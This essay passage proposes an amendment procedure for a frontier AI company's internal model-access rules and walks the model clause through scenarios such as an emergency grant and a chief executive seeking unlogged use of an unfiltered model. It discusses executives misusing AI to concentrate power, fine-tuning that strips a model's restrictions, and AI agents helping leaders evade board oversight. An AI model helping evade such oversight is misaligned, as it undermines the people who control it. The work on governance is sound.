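A duty to disclose works only if someone who learns of a change can pressure the company over it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic stopped hiding the model's limit on AI research after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". None of these critics had a vote or a veto. OpenAI's quick amendment of its military contract is a similar case.

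Anthropic disclosed the February revision prominently and explained it at length, but it did not restore the commitment, even though the critics were well informed. The critics of Fable 5 had been paying customers complaining about the product, and Anthropic could satisfy them without giving up much. The people who might have benefited from a pause were mostly strangers to the company, which could have lost its market position by pausing. Disclosure is therefore likely to do the least to protect the access rules that matter most, because their beneficiaries are also strangers and customers would never see a breach.

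A power to block a change depends less on how people react, because the old rule stays in force until a second body consents. Few bodies outside the AI companies have such a power over the companies' rules. OpenAI needs California's consent to rewrite its agreement with the state, but that agreement covers OpenAI's governance, not the details of who may use a model.

Amodei has proposed two further measures that would regulate what companies do internally. One would let the government block internal training and use of a frontier model, as well as its release, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports this but expects disputed judgment calls, because the science of measuring such risks is immature. Officials with this power could stop everyone at a company from using a dangerous model, but they might not know if the company had exempted one executive from a rule on supervision.

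The other measure, which Anthropic has begun to adopt voluntarily, would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees to check whether safety controls work as described. An evaluator at the example company might hear about the weekend exception on the Friday the committee adopted it, about a month before SB 53 required the company to publish it. The evaluator could warn the trustees or the government, but the session could still go ahead on Saturday unless someone had the power to suspend the exception.

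## An amendment procedure for an access policy, worked through

A clause of about a page could give the example company's outside reviewer the power to stop Friday's exception before Saturday's session. Deciding what the clause should protect is harder, but recent work on how AI could concentrate power helps.

### Access rules in the literature on AI and power

The fullest proposals come from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a few people could use AI to seize a country. Coups have always needed willing soldiers and officials, and sufficiently advanced AI could replace them. The danger grows if only a handful of executives have access to models for hacking, weapons design and strategy. Davidson and colleagues think a chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access, perhaps to work faster or reduce legal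 liability, and that employees would find this hard to prevent. They had in mind AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025.

They would have companies log and monitor all use of models without guardrails, or require several people to approve it. Instead of keeping such models, a company could train one for a particular test and delete it afterwards. Security measures should work even against the most senior executives. Where a company keeps powerful capabilities private, its board, auditors and parts of government should get the same level of access as its executives.

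Some of these ideas also appear in writing from AI companies. In January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, listed AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to gain power, and doubted that ordinary corporate governance was enough to govern them. He suggested that companies publicly commit not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing power unaccountably. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is to prevent dangerous use of its models "within Anthropic itself."

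Another approach relies on the models to refuse improper requests. Under its constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes this passage with approval. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that employees may use or build "helpful-only" versions, which developers design to comply with any request. Meta's Oversight Board adds, in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, that the document has little on how anyone would hold Anthropic itself to account.

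Much of the work from 2026 is about informing outsiders. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI developers, whose legal duties mostly begin when they release a model, with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and have real-time data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that companies report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, and how the company governs them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing outside assessors inside companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both run pilots of limited scope.

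Little of this concerns how access rules change. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. It argues that no company can remove government oversight by itself, and that safeguards are harder to remove if they are well established, well justified and easy to work with. A leader who never sees a clear opportunity to seize power may also never think of doing so. These are good reasons to adopt the safeguards early, but they don't settle who has to agree before a company removes one.

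In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask who inside a company can stop a decision, who outside checks it, and what those outsiders can do if they disagree. They say that outsiders at most AI developers today can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. They want a named person to be responsible for each important decision, and someone whose pay doesn't depend on the outcome to challenge it in writing before it's made. An amendment to an access policy should meet this standard.

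### A model clause

The following illustrative clause assumes that the board has passed a resolution ordering the access committee to follow the clause, and that the trustees appoint the outside reviewer.

1. The protected rules are the second-person rule, the logging rule, the rules on the committee's seats and the reviewer's powers, and this clause. All other access rules are ordinary.
2. Three of the five members may change an ordinary rule after two working days' notice. Any member may insist on the protected procedure instead, unless the reviewer finds the objection plainly unfounded.
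3. To change, replace or reinterpret a protected rule, four-fifths of all seats must vote in favor, including at least one outside member.
4. The proposer must send the exact wording and the reasons to every member, the trustees and the reviewer. The committee may vote no sooner than 14 days later, after reading the reviewer's written opinion.
5. A change that loosens a protected rule takes effect no sooner than 30 days after the notice, and only if the reviewer certifies that it complies with this clause. A change that tightens one takes effect as soon as it passes.
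6. During a security incident, four members, including an outside member, may suspend a protected rule other than this clause for named people, for up to 30 days. Any two members may end the suspension, and only the procedure in provisions 3 to 5 can extend it.
7. For a year after a new permission takes effect, its proposer and the committee's members may not use it or have anyone use it for their private purposes.
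8. No one may approve their own access, or use an unfiltered model without a log that the reviewer can read. The committee may not change or suspend this provision, and the board may do so only with the trustees' consent.

Another company could reasonably make several of these choices differently. No study shows that 30 days is the right wait, but it gives the trustees time to meet and speak to the directors. It also matches the length of an emergency suspension, so a committee that starts the slow procedure on the first day of an emergency can finish before the suspension runs out.

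The mention of an outside member in provision 3 has no effect while the committee has five seats, because any four members include an outsider. It would matter on a committee of ten, where eight insiders could reach four-fifths by themselves.

The second-person rule is protected but isn't part of the core in provision 8. One person may soon start thousands of automated tests an hour, so a company might need to replace the second person with something else. It is harder to imagine a good reason for letting people approve their own access.

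The clause also requires the trustees to ratify only changes to the core. Requiring ratification for other changes would make abuse less likely, but every honest correction would then need another meeting. A company with weak outside members should probably require it for other changes too. The notice goes to a small group, not to the public. Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that the public should be able to observe and criticize the people who make the hardest decisions about advanced AI. Publishing a summary of each proposal to loosen a protected rule would serve that aim without revealing security details.

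### A routine research role

Suppose the head of research wants a new role for ten chemists, who would check an internal model's answers for errors. The model keeps its filters and the software logs every session. On Monday the head of research sends the wording to the other members. Nobody objects, three members approve it on Thursday, and the chemists start work on Friday. Provision 7 bars the head of research from personally using the new role for a year, but that makes little difference here.

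Three members could defeat the proposal by voting against it or staying away. One member could delay it by insisting on the protected procedure, which requires four votes and at least 30 days. If the objection were frivolous, the reviewer could send the proposal back to the ordinary procedure within a day or two.

The procedure is weakest when a role is more powerful than it looks. Suppose the role's description also lets the chemists fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). Forethought warns that any fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its original restrictions, and researchers fine-tune models all the time. The role would then give ten people the means to make an unfiltered model, although the policy mentioned only a filtered one. If the outside trustee notices this by Thursday, the reviewer should agree that the proposal affects a protected rule. The head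 of research could then drop fine-tuning from the role, or have the software log each fine-tuning run and test the resulting model.

If nobody notices, the role passes as routine. Two working days is little time for an outside member with another job to read a technical document. The committee could require every proposal to answer a few standard questions, such as whether the role allows fine-tuning or access to weights. It should also treat any fine-tuned model as unfiltered until someone has tested it.

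### An urgent grant during a security incident

At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the head of security finds an intruder in the company's network. Staff can close the stolen accounts within minutes because doing so doesn't change any rule. But the filtered model refuses to analyze the intruder's malware, and only one analyst with the right skills is awake, so the second-person rule bars the analyst from using an unfiltered model.

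The head of security declares an incident and asks the committee to suspend the second-person rule for four named analysts. The members vote by phone. The chief executive, the head of research and the outside director agree, which makes four votes, including one from an outsider. An administrator grants the access by 4 a.m. and sets the software to end it automatically, so nobody has to remember to revoke it. Logging continues throughout, and the reviewer reads the logs on Monday.

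The two outsiders could have stopped the grant by both refusing, and they can end it at any time without the insiders' help. Requiring all five votes would have let either outsider block it alone, but one member who slept through the call could then have delayed the analysts' access.

Even so, the procedure fails if neither outsider answers the phone. The analysts would have to work with weaker tools or break the rule, and they would probably break it. The trustees should name two substitutes in advance. The logging rule in provision 8 could cause worse trouble. If the intruder has disabled the log server, the rule forbids all use of unfiltered models just when the analysts need one. The company should keep a second logging system on separate machines rather than let the committee suspend logging in an emergency, because that power would give the committee a reason to declare emergencies.

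The outsiders will also have to rely on what the head of security tells them at 3 a.m., because they can't judge for themselves whether the incident is real. The reviewer may find out only after the access has been in use for two days. The later check still has some value, since anyone who invents an incident leaves a log of how they used the access.

Expiry dates are a common proposal for limiting AI's powers. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends that AI systems' authority to make decisions should lapse unless someone renews it, as many emergency powers do. Finland's border law shows that a large majority can keep renewing an exception. Provision 6 makes an extension harder to get than the original grant, but it doesn't stop the head of security from declaring a new incident on day 31. The reviewer should ask for evidence that the second incident differs from the first.

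A government order can also create an emergency, and a lawful order overrides a company's policy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes how recent US measures are moving decisions about who may use frontier models out of open politics and into national security. The committee could not refuse a lawful order, but it could log the access granted under it unless the order forbids that.

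### The chief executive's private project

The chief executive now asks for unlogged access to an unfiltered model for a private project, saying that the work is confidential and that logs could be used against the company in a lawsuit. Under the company's original rules, three votes would have been enough, and the session could have started that afternoon.

Under the clause, the committee cannot vote on the request because provision 8 forbids unlogged use. The reviewer can reject the request the same day, and an administrator who receives the order can refuse it by citing a single sentence. The chief executive would need the board and the trustees to change provision 8. Even if they did, provision 7 would keep the chief executive from using the new permission for a year.

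The chief executive could instead accept the logs and ask only to work alone. The committee may approve this change to the second-person rule, but the chief executive's own vote wouldn't count, because no one may approve their own access. All four other members would have to agree, so either outsider could block the change. If they agreed, the chief executive would still have to wait about 13 months: 30 days for the change to take effect and then the year in provision 7.

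A third version of the request needs no amendment. The chief executive could describe the project as company research, get another executive's approval, and use the model with a subordinate in the room. The clause gives little protection against this, since the subordinate is unlikely to object. The reviewer may work out from the logs that the project is private, but only after the model has done some of the work. Requiring the second person to come from outside the chief executive's chain of command would give more protection.

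The chief executive might also bypass the committee. At a poorly attended board meeting, three of seven directors could repeal the resolution that makes the clause binding. The directors whom the trustees elect can prevent this by attending, or by having the resolution written into the company's certificate. Use of a copy of the weights on another machine would not be logged, so the clause also depends on the company's security.

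In a few years there may be no human administrator to refuse the order. Forethought expects that AI systems could replace most of a developer's staff, leaving a few executives in direct control of those systems. If an AI agent manages the permissions and follows the chief executive's instructions, provision 5 offers no protection. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a company's AI systems should not help executives undermine the board's oversight of those executives. The example company's agent should therefore reject any protected change that lacks the reviewer's certificate, and changes to the agent's instructions should also count as protected changes.

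The company should test the whole procedure before it needs it. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider a power to stop something "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. Once a quarter, the reviewer could submit a fake amendment with only three votes and see whether the software rejects it.

### Speed and early mistakes

People who work on AI have good reason to distrust slow procedures. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who needs a whole day to say hello, and notes that in four years AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A sensible rule may become useless within months, and 30 days is a long time to wait for permission to fix it.

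The 30-day wait applies only to changes that loosen a few rules, which answers part of this objection. The company can add a research role in days, and it can tighten supervision once the 14 days' notice is over and four members have voted for the change. Speed is also a reason to have the longer wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that stock exchanges halt trading at a level they set in advance, when everyone was calm, because prices can move faster than people can think. But if a badly written logging rule blocks useful safety research, the wait still sets the researchers back a month relative to a competitor without such a rule.

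A more worrying objection is that the first version of any policy will contain mistakes, and entrenchment preserves them. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi thinks it is "very obviously too early" for Anthropic to make that document hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft on extremely difficult questions. Yet in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi also observes that Anthropic can change its safety policy at any time, so the central principle is trust. Both remarks are fair, and they suggest that a company should entrench only the rules it would want under almost any circumstances. A rule against approving one's own access is a much better candidate than a theory of how an AI should behave.

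The company could start even smaller, by adopting provision 8 alone and adding the rest after six months of experience. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older safeguards in other fields and found that almost all began as a single rule. The company should let permissions expire by default, but not protections. If the logging rule lapsed unless four members renewed it, the two outsiders would need the votes of two insiders to keep it. Protections should instead get a scheduled review at which the reviewer recommends corrections.

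Narrow access may itself be one of the early mistakes. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricting advanced models to selected users could consolidate power in a few companies and government agencies. *Model access for third parties* argues that outsiders should have access similar to that of a developer's own staff, and Forethought wants the same for auditors and legislators. An amendment clause could make matters worse if it protected the list of permitted users. The model clause therefore protects supervision but leaves the list among the ordinary rules, so three members can admit a university or a government laboratory within a week.

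### Outsiders who fail and owners who object

The four-vote rule assumes that at least one outsider is present and independent. Absence does limited damage, because an empty seat counts as a vote against. If both outside seats are vacant, the committee can neither loosen nor correct a protected rule. But the three insiders could still change ordinary rules, and they could pass a change to a protected rule as an ordinary one because no member would insist on the protected procedure. The reviewer should therefore also be able to insist on it.

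Capture is more serious, since the insiders need only one of the two outsiders. If each outsider independently has a one-in-ten chance of siding with the chief executive regardless of the merits, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one will. Requiring both outsiders' votes would cut this to 1 percent, but either could then block every correction. The clause instead relies on the reviewer and the protected core to guard against capture. A reviewer with an employee's access, like the assessors in the pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI, would depend less on what executives choose to show. But a reviewer who works alongside the staff every day may come to share their views, which is one reason for a single fixed term.

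Owners and managers can object that the decision should be theirs, because the owners' money is at stake, the managers know the technology, and nobody elected the outsiders. Fried and Reiter (2026) develop this objection in detail in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They call people who can override investors for the sake of a mission "agents without principals" because such people answer to nobody. Critics usually expect these people to give in to commercial pressure, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also overreach and harm both the investors and the mission.

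Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when the directors dismissed Sam Altman, nearly destroyed the company, and mostly lost their seats.

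These two failures support giving outsiders narrow powers, though two is a small number and the Ben & Jerry's arrangement had worked quietly for about 20 years. The directors of Ben & Jerry's could start a costly dispute, and OpenAI's could remove the chief executive. The outsiders on the access committee can do neither, and their main power is to refuse to loosen a handful of rules. The owners lose very little if the chief executive can't use a model in secret, and the restriction may even protect them, because a scandal over secret use would hurt them too.

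Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies do society much good, since rivals will take any profitable opportunity a guarded company declines. This is a strong argument against expecting one company's outsiders to hold back a product, but a weaker one against a logging rule, because a company loses hardly any business by logging its executives' sessions.

The owners' strongest objection is to provision 8, which lets the trustees block a change that the whole board supports. Trustees who answer to nobody could use this veto to bargain over something else, and the rule might one day turn out to be wrong. Fried and Reiter think the stockholders' failsafe at Anthropic, which they call a "kill switch", reduces the risk to investors, though it also weakens the trustees. The example company could offer its owners a narrower power, letting a large supermajority of stockholders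 repeal provision 8 after public notice, with the executives' shares not counted.
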